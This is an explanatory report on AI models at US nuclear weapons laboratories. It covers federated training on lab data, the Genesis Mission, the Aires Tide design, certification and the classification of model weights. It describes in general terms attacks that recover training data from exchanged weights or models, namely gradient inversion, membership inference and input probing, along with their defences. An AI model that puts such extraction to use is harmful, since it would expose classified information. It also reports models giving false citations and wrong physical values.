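| 70 billion weights | 38 hours | 12 hours | Not finished |

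The largest model took less time to train than the middle one because it ran on 64 chips instead of four. In each row, the three sites together finish sooner than one site training on all the papers because they work at the same time, but they still take much longer than Sandia does to train on its own third. If the other two sites trained about as fast as Sandia, the three spent roughly 13 of the middle model's 28 hours exchanging weights and waiting, including time in the supercomputer queues.

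These times show that the method runs, but not that the resulting model performs well. The team chose public papers partly so that it could compare the federated model with one trained on all the papers in one place, which isn't possible with documents the laboratories can't pool. The published results include training speeds but not that comparison. Carlson reports that adding reinforcement learning, in which another language model grades the answers, improved performance but required much more computing during training. He gives no figures for the improvement.

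*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different experiment that provides better evidence. Four Department of Energy supercomputers, none of them at the weapons laboratories, jointly fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on chemistry problems, with each site using a different branch of chemistry. Over eight rounds, the shared model's error on test problems fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it consistently did better than the model any site had trained alone. Averaging can therefore combine specialised knowledge from several places. The method might do less well on decades of weapons reports, which are much less tidy than a public collection of chemistry exercises.

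### Whether the data were classified

It is unclear from Sandia's announcement whether the prototype was trained on classified documents. Sandia described the data as unique to each laboratory and not easily shareable, which could also be true of unclassified files. Hammond's remark about classified datasets concerned NNSA's future needs.

Nvidia's *Industry Use Cases* describes the prototype as training a model across three "classified systems". This may be right, but Nvidia supplied only the coordinating software, and it cites Sandia's announcement, which does not call the systems classified.

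Kotevska and Carlson's paper, whose authors include two Sandia researchers, gives a clearer order of events. The team first tried the software on unclassified papers. It then installed the finished workflow on "larger classified machines including El Capitan" and used it to train models on proprietary data from the three laboratories. The paper also mentions a "classified portion" of the work that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce.

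By September 2026, the laboratories had trained models on classified computers with their own data, some of which were very probably classified. The evidence is a little short of proof, because "proprietary" does not mean classified and a classified computer can hold unclassified documents. It is also unclear whether the models learned from warhead designs or nuclear test measurements.

### What the exchanged weights reveal

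Some information about the documents leaves each site with the trained weights, even though the documents stay there. The server has both the weights it sent to a laboratory and the weights that came back, and subtracting one from the other shows the change that the laboratory's documents caused. A language model has a separate set of input weights for each token, and training mainly changes the sets for tokens that occur in the text. Someone who compared the weights could therefore get some idea of which unusual terms a laboratory's files contain.

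Kotevska and colleagues cite two more ambitious attacks. In gradient inversion, the attacker looks for training data that would have produced the observed change in the weights. In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and tests whether the model trained on it, for example by checking whether the model predicts its wording suspiciously well. Both attacks are much harder when the change combines hours of training on hundreds of millions of tokens than when it comes from a handful of documents, though Kotevska and colleagues note that nobody has validated a measurement of this leakage for deployed systems that large.

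Encryption can hide each laboratory's contribution from the server and reveal only the average, but this works better with many participants than with three. In the example above, the first site contributed 0.30 with a share of one quarter. It can subtract its part, 0.075, from the new weight of 0.525 and divide the remaining 0.45 by three quarters. The result, 0.60, is the average of the other two sites' weights. The first site can't work out either weight separately, but if there were only one other site, it would know that site's weight exactly.

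Another defence, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single document has a noticeable effect on the weights. The noise can also make the model worse, and according to Kotevska and colleagues, attempts to limit this have worked only in controlled settings so far. In the laboratories' project, the sites share only weights with each other, and security controls and reviews before release are meant to manage the remaining risk. The paper doesn't specify which controls.

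The laboratories have less to fear from one another than rival companies would, because their staff hold clearances and work for the same agency. The greater risk is that the finished model, which all three receive, could reproduce the shared data. Among the subjects for further research, Sandia's announcement lists making sure that the model does not "memorize or replicate" this data, so the laboratories evidently did not consider the problem solved.

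### Other ways to give a model secret knowledge

Sandia was trying several methods before the federated project. In October 2024, Siefert and Harper showed colleagues how to run a model, fine-tune it and connect it to a document search (*My Very First Large(ish) Language Model*). A laboratory can also train a model from scratch.

| Method | Cost | Accuracy | Removing a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply documents with the question | Lowest, with no training | Good for exact figures, if the search finds the right passage | Delete the document and any saved copies or logs |
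| Fine-tune a finished model | Hours or days of computing, more with reinforcement learning | Better for specialist language and patterns across many documents, worse for exact figures | Go back to the original weights and train again without it |
| Train from scratch | By far the highest | Poor unless the laboratory adds a vast amount of other text | Start again from the beginning |

The accuracy column is a judgement based on how the methods work, because the laboratories have not published a comparison on their own questions. When a model reads a document, it can quote a figure and name the file, so an engineer can check it. A model that has only trained on the document may get the figure slightly wrong and have no file to cite. Searching works badly when an answer depends on hundreds of reports, because the amount of text a user can supply is often limited.

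Access is also easier to control when a model searches restricted files than when it is fine-tuned on them. Fortune (2026) describes systems for the US government in which the model processes sensitive information that stays in secure libraries. Software can check a user's permission before opening a file. After fine-tuning, all users share the same weights, so a permission check on the original file no longer protects what the model learned from it.

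A cheaper kind of fine-tuning makes the knowledge easier to remove, though only all at once. Engineers leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter consists of two narrow tables of 4,096 by 16, whose product the software adds to the original:

adapted weights = original weights + (first narrow table × second narrow table)

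The original table has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many. NVIDIA's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* recommends adapters for large models because the sites then have much less to exchange. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly but removes everything the adapter learned, so a laboratory that wants to remove only one report has to train a new adapter without that report.

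The laboratories appear to have exchanged full sets of weights, given how much trouble they had with memory. Removing a report from the 8-billion-weight model later would take about another 28 hours of training on the test's hardware and dataset. The laboratories would also have to find and destroy the old copies at all three sites, which could be harder.

Training from scratch would avoid dependence on a company's model, but the laboratories have far too little text for it. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times as much as Sandia's initial set. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2025) describes a federated method for training language models from scratch across poorly connected sites, but the method doesn't supply the missing text. In December 2024, Sandia and the chip company Cerebras demonstrated training a model with a trillion weights. This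 is evidence that Sandia can get hardware for a model of that size, but a useful one would need mostly public text.

A laboratory can also combine the methods. A model that has learned the laboratories' vocabulary in training may interpret a report found by a search tool better. The laboratory could then train the model on general knowledge of its field and keep the most sensitive figures in documents, where it can control and delete them.

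### Physics models

The laboratories are also starting to use federated training for models that don't process language. Carlson reports that his team is adapting the workflow to train large "PDE models" for the Genesis Mission. PDE stands for partial differential equation, the type of equation that describes how quantities such as temperature and pressure change through space and time. A simple one describes heat spreading along a metal bar:

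∂*T*/∂*t* = *α* × ∂²*T*/∂*x*²

Here *T* is the temperature, *t* is time, *x* is the position along the bar and *α* measures how well the metal spreads heat. A conventional simulation divides the bar into small pieces and calculates the temperature of each piece, one short time step after another. Engineers run many of these simulations and train a model on the results to predict later temperatures from earlier ones. The trained model can often skip most of the steps and give an approximate answer much faster, which helps engineers who want to try thousands of variants of a part.

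A laboratory that runs short of training data for a physics model can run more simulations, but it can't produce more old test reports. A model trained on simulations learns their errors along with their physics. It can also be badly wrong about conditions outside the range of its training data, without any sign of the error.

A physics model would also contain secrets in a different form. If the simulations included classified shapes or material properties, someone with a copy of the model could work out some of that information by trying many inputs and studying the results, even though the model couldn't produce it as text. Guardrails that make a chatbot refuse questions would be of little use, because the user enters numbers and gets numbers back. Carlson doesn't specify which physics the models will cover or whether the simulations are classified.

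### The Pentagon's plans

MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing plans for secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Its source was a US defence official speaking on background, and the Pentagon did not comment on the plans.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a proposal to train a copy of a company's model in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, which company staff with clearances would see only in rare cases. Before any classified training, the Pentagon would test the models on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

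The reports give surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples of the classified data, and don't mention nuclear data. Most nuclear design information is probably outside the plan, because it belongs to the Department of Energy and its laboratories. But the Pentagon has its own nuclear information, such as how its forces handle the weapons in their custody, and the reports don't rule out that the plan includes it.

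The Decoder also wrote that until then AI models could only read classified data, not learn from it. That may have been true of the Pentagon's commercial language models, but Hammond had called for training on classified datasets at NNSA three months earlier. The two approaches also differ in who does the training. The laboratories' own staff trained open models they had downloaded, so Meta did not need access to the documents. The Pentagon's plan would give it more capable commercial models but also bring AI companies closer to the secret data.

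Reports since March have mostly been about running models rather than training them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who estimated that the move away from Anthropic's models was about 90% complete. The article refers to "military-tuned" models but doesn't explain the tuning, which could have used unclassified data or involved only new instructions. Neither report is evidence that the plan to train on classified data has gone ahead.

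## What the models are used for in nuclear weapons work

Most public information about how AI models are used in nuclear weapons work comes from the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025. The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort with the Manhattan Project but does not contain the word "weapon". The fields it lists are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors.

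The Genesis Mission came to include nuclear weapons work through the Department of Energy, which was assigned to run it. *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the department's statement on the day of the launch, includes the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile among the mission's aims. The department's first list of challenges, released in February 2026, included the seven on nuclear weapons and national security.

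### What the order requires

The order requires the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform must combine the department's supercomputers and secure clouds with government datasets and AI agents, and provide "foundation models", which are large models trained on broad data from a field and adaptable to many tasks in it. The computers must support both training and inference, so the order covers training models on government data as well as running finished ones, but it leaves open whether any model may train on classified data.

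The order's clauses on secrecy mostly repeat existing duties. The platform must meet classification and supply-chain rules. Outside partners who use its data, models or computers must comply with classification and export controls, and the department must vet them. These clauses don't give AI companies any new right to see Restricted Data. The order instructs the Secretary to write policies on ownership and standard agreements for sharing models, but it doesn't settle who owns a model that a company and a laboratory develop together.

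The deadlines ran from the date of the order:

- 60 days to list at least 20 challenges
- 90 days to identify the available computers
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and to plan how to add more
- 240 days to review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments
- 270 days to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge
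- one year for the first annual report to the president

The 270 days ended on 21 August 2026. Two months earlier, NNSA (2026) had presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle, as the platform's "first tangible demonstration". Because the order only required the department to try, it could hardly have missed the deadline.

The challenges also test the platform. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* calls them "stress tests" that should cut the time to a solution from years to months. The department's February list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, had separate entries for joining weapon design to production and for removing red tape from production. Its expanded list, *Genesis Mission*, seems to have merged both into a single entry on experiments, design, production and "nuclear deterrence outcomes".

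The Genesis Mission had 33 challenges by July, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One of the new ones is a joint effort by the Pentagon and NNSA. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes its purpose as using agentic AI to help design, test and certify components for conventional and nuclear weapons faster.

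### What the mission costs and what it has delivered

Published figures for the mission's cost range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $5 billion because they cover different spending. The Department of Energy put $320 million into its first round of investments in December 2025. In March 2026 it invited proposals for another $293 million, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026).

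The larger figure dates from July, when the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) added up commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, mistakenly attributed the whole sum to the Department of Energy. By FedScoop's figures, the Pentagon accounts for about $1.5 billion of it and plans to commit most of that in the 2027 fiscal year, so part of the $5 billion was planned future spending.

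| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $320 million | The Department of Energy's first investments, December 2025 |
| $293 million | Its call for proposals, March 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, July 2026 |
| $2.5 billion | Contributions from industry, including computing and access to models |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling for the department's Genesis work in a Senate draft for 2027, not yet law |

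The last two figures come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers of Congress refused. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits its impact. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research to pay for the mission.

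By late November 2026 the department had unveiled the platform and prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, though Gil said a huge amount of that work remained. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. The largest recent awards went to civilian science. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes work on subjects including fusion, rare earths, chip design and enzymes. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the mission's projects, including work on fusion energy and nuclear fuel.

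The mission has also released public software, the "Genesis Agent Skills", which helps researchers use AI coding tools. Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2026) names ten laboratories that contributed to it, none of them a weapons laboratory. The awards and the software reveal little about weapons work. The most detailed public example of that work is Aires Tide.

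### Aires Tide

A nuclear weapon shakes and heats up on its way to a target. The laboratories and the armed forces measure this by flying replicas that contain sensors but no fissile material. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, wrote in War on the Rocks that an ordinary test vehicle costs $1–2 million and that the laboratories depend on the armed forces' crowded test schedule. Aires Tide is a cheaper vehicle that the laboratories can build themselves. Its full-size version is a metal cone 11 feet (3.4 metres) long.

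Engineers began by entering specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, which produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan narrowed these down. The engineers and the AI model then repeatedly revised the remaining designs. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* describes the middle of this process in more detail. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said his team had connected the AI to its simulation tools. If an engineer wanted a structure that held the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Scientists at Los Alamos similarly use the chatbot as an interface to simulations of nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua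 Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026).

None of this requires anyone to train the model on secret data, because the specifications and simulation results can go in as input.

NNSA has not named the model, and Williams called it only "a frontier commercial AI model". But SIGNAL Media's list of the tools includes "OpenAI Version 3", which is almost certainly o3, the model on Venado. The list also includes an AI computer named "ANATO", probably a mishearing of Venado, so the article isn't a perfect record of what the engineers said.

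It is also a little unclear how much of the vehicle the AI designed. Williams wrote that its "principal designer was another machine". Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* makes the narrower claim that AI tools designed the internal shape and structure, including where the sensors go, and helped the vehicle withstand heat and stress.

A large 3D printer made the body from a powdered nickel alloy. Eight lasers melted the powder one thin layer at a time, and the seven sections of the cone formed at the same time, one inside another. The nested sections were 18 inches high until workers took them apart and assembled the cone to its full length. Printing took less than six days.

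In May 2026 the team dropped two vehicles from a balloon at 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and recovered one. SIGNAL Media reports that both were smaller versions, and Sandia describes the one it dropped on 19 May as half-scale. NNSA announced two successful flight tests without mentioning the scale. The 11-foot version went on display on the National Mall in Washington.

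A drop from that height is a fairly gentle test. Even without air resistance, the vehicle could not have fallen faster than:

√(2 × 9.8 m/s² × 9,750 m) ≈ 440 metres per second

A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres per second. At that speed, each kilogram of it has about 250 times as much kinetic energy as a kilogram of the dropped vehicle, and the air turns much of that energy into heat. The drops could show that the vehicle was stable and that its sensors worked under conditions closer to those of a bomb falling from an aircraft, but not that it would survive a missile flight.

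### How much of the saving is due to AI

NNSA says the laboratories developed Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Sandia repeats the cost figure, but its dates imply a smaller gain in speed, of about 4.8 times. It says researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. NNSA may have measured a different part of the work, such as manufacturing alone, but it didn't publish the calculation.

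The Genesis Mission also probably does not deserve all the credit, because the work began in October 2025 and Trump did not sign the order until late November. The laboratories already had Venado, El Capitan and a commercial model by then.

Williams estimated the saving at "perhaps a tenfold reduction in cost per flight test". This can be consistent with a vehicle that is 15 times cheaper, because a flight test has other costs too. Suppose that a vehicle used to cost *V* and that the rest of the test costs *R* before and after. A tenfold saving overall then means:

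(*V* + *R*) ÷ (*V*/15 + *R*) = 10, so *R* = *V*/27

For a vehicle that used to cost $1.5 million, the rest of the test would have to cost about $56,000. That might pay for a balloon drop but not for a missile launch. Williams may have been giving a rough figure. If he had a more expensive kind of flight in mind, the two claims are inconsistent.

Even if the savings are real, some come from 3D printing. Sandia attributes a significant part of Aires Tide's savings to printing the sections at the same time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fine-tuning flight testing* describes an earlier rocket flight with a 3D-printed titanium vehicle from the same Kansas City plant's New Mexico operation, and praises the test for its low cost and quick pace. An AI model may have helped to find a shape that suited the printer, but engineers have long used ordinary optimisation software for such problems.

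The best way to measure AI's contribution would be to give a second team the same specifications, simulations and printer, but no language model. Sandia doesn't appear to have done this. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratory has data for comparing cost and time, but the article doesn't include the comparison. It is unclear whether the published savings account for salaries and supercomputer time, or whether the AI's design is better than one experienced engineers would have produced more slowly.

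Aires Tide is also a much easier design problem than a warhead. Williams wrote that it "is not a weapon", and Sandia says it built the vehicle as a demonstrator, not for production. The team could print several versions and drop them from a balloon, but a physicist designing a nuclear explosive cannot test the complete device under the current moratorium. Aires Tide is good evidence that an AI model can help engineers design a test vehicle quickly, but weak evidence that it could help as much with a warhead.

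### From upkeep to new weapons

Studying how plutonium ages is the clearest case of upkeep. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that Venado is already helping with it. The most common isotope in weapons has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so the share of it that decays in 40 years is:

1 − 2^(−40/24,100) ≈ 0.00115, or about one atom in 870

When a plutonium atom decays, it leaves a uranium atom and a helium atom and knocks many neighbouring atoms out of place. Scientists need to know whether the metal still behaves as it did when it was new. A language model can find old measurements, write software to analyse them and set up simulations, but it can't make new measurements. If scientists find that the plutonium will last, the weapon stays as it is.

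Other uses protect people from nuclear threats or support experiments. Scientific American describes challenges to trace radioactive material back to its source and to search satellite images for signs that someone is moving it illegally. Another challenge would create an automated assistant that schedules experiments on weapon behaviour and adjusts them as they run. AI would also help with safety planning at hazardous production sites, which could save time on paperwork, but mistakes could hurt workers.

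The laboratories can make a weapon's explosives safer and its parts cheaper without giving the weapon a new purpose. The explosive that compresses the plutonium should not go off in a fire or a plane crash, so the laboratories look for materials that withstand accidents and still perform reliably. AI can help by predicting the properties of candidate materials before chemists make them. Williams says the laboratories already 3D-print some stockpile components, and Aires Tide's method could help redesign more of them for printing.

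In War on the Rocks, Williams describes goals that go beyond checking whether old plutonium still works. He says the platform will be used to improve warhead designs. He also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record", meaning weapons in addition to those the government has already approved and budgeted for. He calls them "tailored" and "bespoke", and wants them soon enough to influence what adversaries decide.

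*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, lists "deploying more and better nuclear weapons" among the aims of the official challenges. This is IFP's reading and is blunter than the government's own wording, but it fits Williams's plans quite well.

In practice, upkeep and design overlap. A laboratory that replaces an old explosive with a safer one has to recalculate how the rest of the weapon will respond, and it uses the same simulations it would use for a new design. A model that helps with upkeep can probably help with design too, which would make an exemption for upkeep alone hard to enforce.

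### How the laboratories check a result

When a model suggests a shape for a bracket, engineers can check it by simulating the bracket, printing one and shaking it until it breaks. A bad suggestion wastes some time but doesn't put a false number into the evidence for a weapon. The risk is greater if the model replaces the simulation, for example by predicting how hot a part will get without solving the equations, because its mistakes then become part of the evidence.

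The laboratories validate a simulation against experiments and also verify that the program solves its equations correctly, often by testing it on problems with known answers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a validation test in which engineers measured the vibration on a rocket flight to find out how well their models predicted it. Sandia could use the data from Aires Tide in the same way, to see whether the vehicle heated and shook as calculated on El Capitan.

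The next step is to decide whether the remaining errors matter. The laboratories compare the margin, which is the distance between what a part can take and what it will have to take, with the uncertainty in both numbers. Suppose that a part can survive 100 units of vibration, give or take 15, and that the simulation predicts 70, give or take 10. If the two errors are independent:

margin ÷ uncertainty = (100 − 70) ÷ √(15² + 10²) = 30 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.7

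A ratio well above one is reassuring. Suppose an AI model produced the prediction, which adds another independent error of 25 units. The uncertainty rises to about 31 and the ratio falls just below one, even though the predicted vibration is the same. To use the AI's prediction, the engineers would have to reduce its error with more tests or make the part stronger.

This works only if the laboratory knows how large the AI's error is. It can estimate the error by comparing predictions with measurements that were not in the training data. For vibration, it can run another test to get those measurements. Its measurements of nuclear explosions end in 1992, and the more a new design differs from the devices tested, the less useful they are for estimating the error. An unusual design by an AI might therefore be harder to certify than an ordinary one by a person, and could increase the pressure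 to resume explosive testing.

People then review the evidence. Los Alamos and Livermore have traditionally examined each other's nuclear designs, partly because a second team with its own programs may notice what the first one missed. If each laboratory independently had a 10% chance of missing an error, both would miss it only 1% of the time. If both relied on the same AI model and the error came from that model, the chance of both missing it could be close to 10%. The laboratories now share o3 and are training a joint model, so they would be wise to have reviewers do some of their work without either model.

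It isn't clear how NNSA will treat AI-generated results when it certifies a weapon. Its joint challenge with the Pentagon includes faster certification of components, so AI may be used in certification as well as design. The risk is modest if AI only prepares documents and finds relevant tests, but if it assesses whether the evidence is good enough, someone would have to check those assessments.

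### Deterrence or an arms race

Williams argues that faster design makes nuclear competition less likely. If the United States can quickly field a weapon to match any new Russian or Chinese one, its rivals have less to gain from building a new kind of weapon. He denies that the country is in an arms race and says it is in "a capabilities race", which is about science and manufacturing.

This could be right if the capability stayed in reserve, because a rival might not bother to seek an advantage it could see would be short-lived. But Williams also wants the weapons themselves, beyond those already planned, and a government in Moscow or Beijing would probably respond by developing more of its own. That government also could not easily tell whether the United States was preparing to answer a new weapon or to introduce one. If quick design discouraged rivals from innovating, a Russian ability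 to design weapons quickly should discourage the United States, but Williams presents foreign competition as a reason to go faster.

Other official statements are harder to reconcile with his distinction. The order describes a "race for global technology dominance", and Williams himself promised "an unmatched strategic edge over our adversaries" in the department's launch statement. Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a social media post in which the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and said the United States would win.

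Treaties do little to slow such a competition. Vox reporter Keating says in the podcast with Anderson and colleagues that not much is left of the agreements between the United States and Russia since the expiration of New START, which capped both countries' long-range nuclear forces. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control official, told him that the two sides are getting out of the habit of nuclear diplomacy. China's growing arsenal adds a third party to any future talks.

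The effect on the actual pace of weapon building may be smaller than either side of the argument assumes. Imagine a new warhead that takes twelve years, three of them for design. If AI made the design work five times faster, the total would fall to:

9 + 3 ÷ 5 = 9.6 years

That saves a fifth of the time, and the remaining years go to production, testing and certification. AI might also shorten some of those steps, but factories still have to make plutonium cores and Congress still has to pay for them. A rival can't see the real schedule, so it might still respond to the sevenfold speedup that NNSA advertises.

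NNSA's other defence is that people stay in charge. Williams says AI can support the expertise and accountability of human decision-makers but never replace them, and that decisions about using nuclear weapons belong to the president alone. The account of Aires Tide partly supports this, since engineers wrote the requirements and made the final choice, but they chose from designs that the AI and the simulations had already narrowed down. Keating mentions "automation bias", the tendency to trust what an automated system recommends. He also cites research in which West Point cadets who had taken a course on AI were less prone to it than the general public, so training reviewers may help.

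### Unreliable answers and dependence

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Oak Ridge, a civilian national laboratory, where 14 teams spent a day in May 2025 trying ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models on research problems in fission and fusion. The models were good at summarising literature, spotting gaps in research and planning experiments. One team used AI-written code to predict the damage in a material with high accuracy.

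The models did much worse on details. No team got code that was ready for serious use, and the models gave some teams wrong values for physical quantities or false citations. Teams that worked with specialised reactor programs could not get working input files despite many attempts. The materials team got a ranking of known alloys but no truly new one.

This is weak evidence about weapons work in late 2026. The teams had only one day, and newer models are much better at writing code. But o3 dates from the same spring as the workshop, so the results are more relevant to Venado than to the best models now available. According to Almeldein and colleagues, the biggest obstacle was the models' lack of access to in-house nuclear data. A classified installation can remove that obstacle by giving the model the right documents, but the model would still make some of the other mistakes.

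Herbert Lin of Stanford told Scientific American that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", which he said it can't do. He was mainly worried about officials evaluating a possible nuclear attack, who may have only minutes to check an answer. Weapon designers have months or years, and can use experiments to check theirs. Unreliable output is therefore a less serious objection to using AI in design than in early warning, as long as the laboratories keep the time and staff to check it.

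If the laboratories responded to AI by training fewer designers, they would eventually have fewer people who could overrule it. Williams counts it as an advantage that AI gets around a shortage of engineering talent, and Turner says it frees engineers from setting up simulations so that they can think about harder problems. Both are real benefits, but setting up simulations is also how young engineers learn to tell when a result looks wrong.

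The laboratories could also come to depend on a company for the next model, as the dispute over Anthropic showed, although a copy on their own computer keeps running. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that faster science will also produce dangerous results, and suggested that the Genesis Mission should pay for cybersecurity and other countermeasures.

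### Britain, France, Russia and China

The other four long-established nuclear powers also gave up test explosions in the 1990s and turned to simulation, so their laboratories have similar reasons to use AI. The size of their test records affects what they could train a model on.

| State | Main weapons laboratories | Declared nuclear tests | Last declared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Atomic Weapons Establishment | 45 | 1991 |
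| France | Military division of the atomic energy commission (CEA) | 210 | 1996 |
| Russia | Institutes at Sarov and Snezhinsk | 715, all by the Soviet Union | 1990 |
| China | China Academy of Engineering Physics | 45 | 1996 |

It is not clear whether any of the foreign weapons laboratories runs a language model on a classified weapons computer or has trained one on weapons data. All of them could do so without an American company's help. Sandia and its partners started from models that anyone can download, and a foreign laboratory could put the same files on its own isolated network. Its government would not have to announce it, so silence from Sarov or the Chinese academy would be weak evidence either way.

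Unlike the others, Britain has a 1958 defence agreement with the United States under which it can receive nuclear weapons information that would otherwise be Restricted Data. The laboratories could perhaps send Britain a model they had trained, or some of its test data, but there is no public indication that they have. France and Britain share a facility for X-ray experiments on weapon materials, which does not require them to share designs or AI models.

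Russia's inherited archive is the closest in size to the American one and could provide valuable training data if it is usable. China has far fewer tests to learn from, so a Chinese weapons model would probably have to rely more on simulations and laboratory experiments. That might make the model less reliable on unfamiliar designs, but Chinese engineers could still use AI for a test vehicle like Aires Tide, which no published account describes as needing nuclear test data.

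## Whether a model trained on secrets is itself a secret, and how its knowledge could leak

US rules on nuclear secrets do not mention model weights. The closest guidance is a set of definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The Department of Energy wrote these definitions with documents, photographs and ordinary computer files in mind, and it decides how to apply them. According to the regulation, the Atomic Energy Act gives the department authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, so an AI company can't decide for itself that a model contains none.

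The rules separate information, meaning facts and knowledge, from "matter", which is anything that holds information, in any form. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals classified information". A file of model weights is clearly matter, but whether it is classified depends on what it contains or reveals. The answer is different for a model that has only run on a classified computer than for one that was trained on secret reports.

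### A model that has only run near secrets

Los Alamos National Laboratory has announced only that it runs o3. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so by the definition above, o3's weights contain no more Restricted Data after a year on Venado than when they arrived.

The copy might still need to be reviewed before anyone could carry it out again. The rules require anyone holding matter that might contain Restricted Data to protect it at the highest classification level it might contain until a qualified person has reviewed it. A drive from a classified computer could hold logs and temporary files as well as weights. To check the weights, the laboratory could compare its copy with the company's original, and an exact match would show that they hadn't changed. If the company altered the model's guardrails for Venado, the laboratory would have to compare its copy with the altered version.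 The examples the company used to alter the guardrails might also be sensitive, since they could reveal what weapon designers need to ask.

The original weights might not be entirely free of Restricted Data either. An unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify a nuclear secret, and according to the rules, the open literature may contain information that is still classified. A company that trains a model on much of the internet may therefore have trained it on some of this information. The rules forbid people with clearances to confirm that such material is classified or accurate.

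### Stored conversations

The saved conversations are more likely than the weights to contain secrets, because engineers put secrets into the conversations. Under the rules, output from a classified computer needs no further review if it is a finished document that an authorised person has reviewed and marked, or a properly marked working paper. Somebody must review any other output under section 1045.30, but that section is the list of definitions, so the reference is probably a mistake.

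A saved conversation most resembles a working paper. The laboratory must date it and mark it with the highest classification it might need. A trained classifier must then review it if the group that produced it sends it elsewhere, files it permanently or keeps it for more than 180 days. This could be a lot of work. If 1,000 people each had ten conversations on 250 working days a year, and a classifier needed five minutes for each conversation:

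1,000 × 10 × 250 × 5 minutes ≈ 208,000 hours a year

That is a full-time job for about 100 people. A laboratory could avoid it by deleting conversations before the 180 days are up, but that would also delete the evidence it would need to investigate a leak.

Some conversations could be classified even if every sentence in them is unclassified on its own. Under the rule on "association", two unclassified facts can make a classified statement when someone combines them in a particular way. Under the rule on "compilation", a large collection of unclassified items can be classified because of how complete or well selected it is. A log of every question a design team asked in a year could well be classified as a compilation, since it would show what the team was worried about. Classifiers never mark the individual parts of a compilation, so nobody could make the log safe by cutting a few sensitive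 lines.

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies existing data markings to training data, prompts and outputs, but has no rule for marking the model itself. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled data, staff must follow the usual procedure for a data spill. The policy does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, so it probably does not apply to weapons work on Venado.

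### A model fine-tuned on Restricted Data

If a model can repeat a classified figure from its training data, its weights contain that figure in the ordinary sense, and the file is classified matter. The case is less clear when a model has trained on secret reports but has not repeated anything from them in tests. Even then, the rules favour caution if the file might contain Restricted Data.

A review may not settle whether a model is classified, because classifiers normally compare a document with a written guide that lists which facts are secret, and nobody can read a file of weights that way. If no guidance applies, the question goes to the department's Director of Classification, who has 30 days to find existing guidance and 90 days to report a new decision. Until then, the laboratory must protect the file as Secret Restricted Data or higher.

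There appears to be no public ruling on whether model weights trained on classified data are themselves classified. The laboratories may well have an internal ruling, since they signed a memorandum before exchanging weights. They would need a general rule rather than a decision on each file, because every retraining that NNSA plans would produce a new file.

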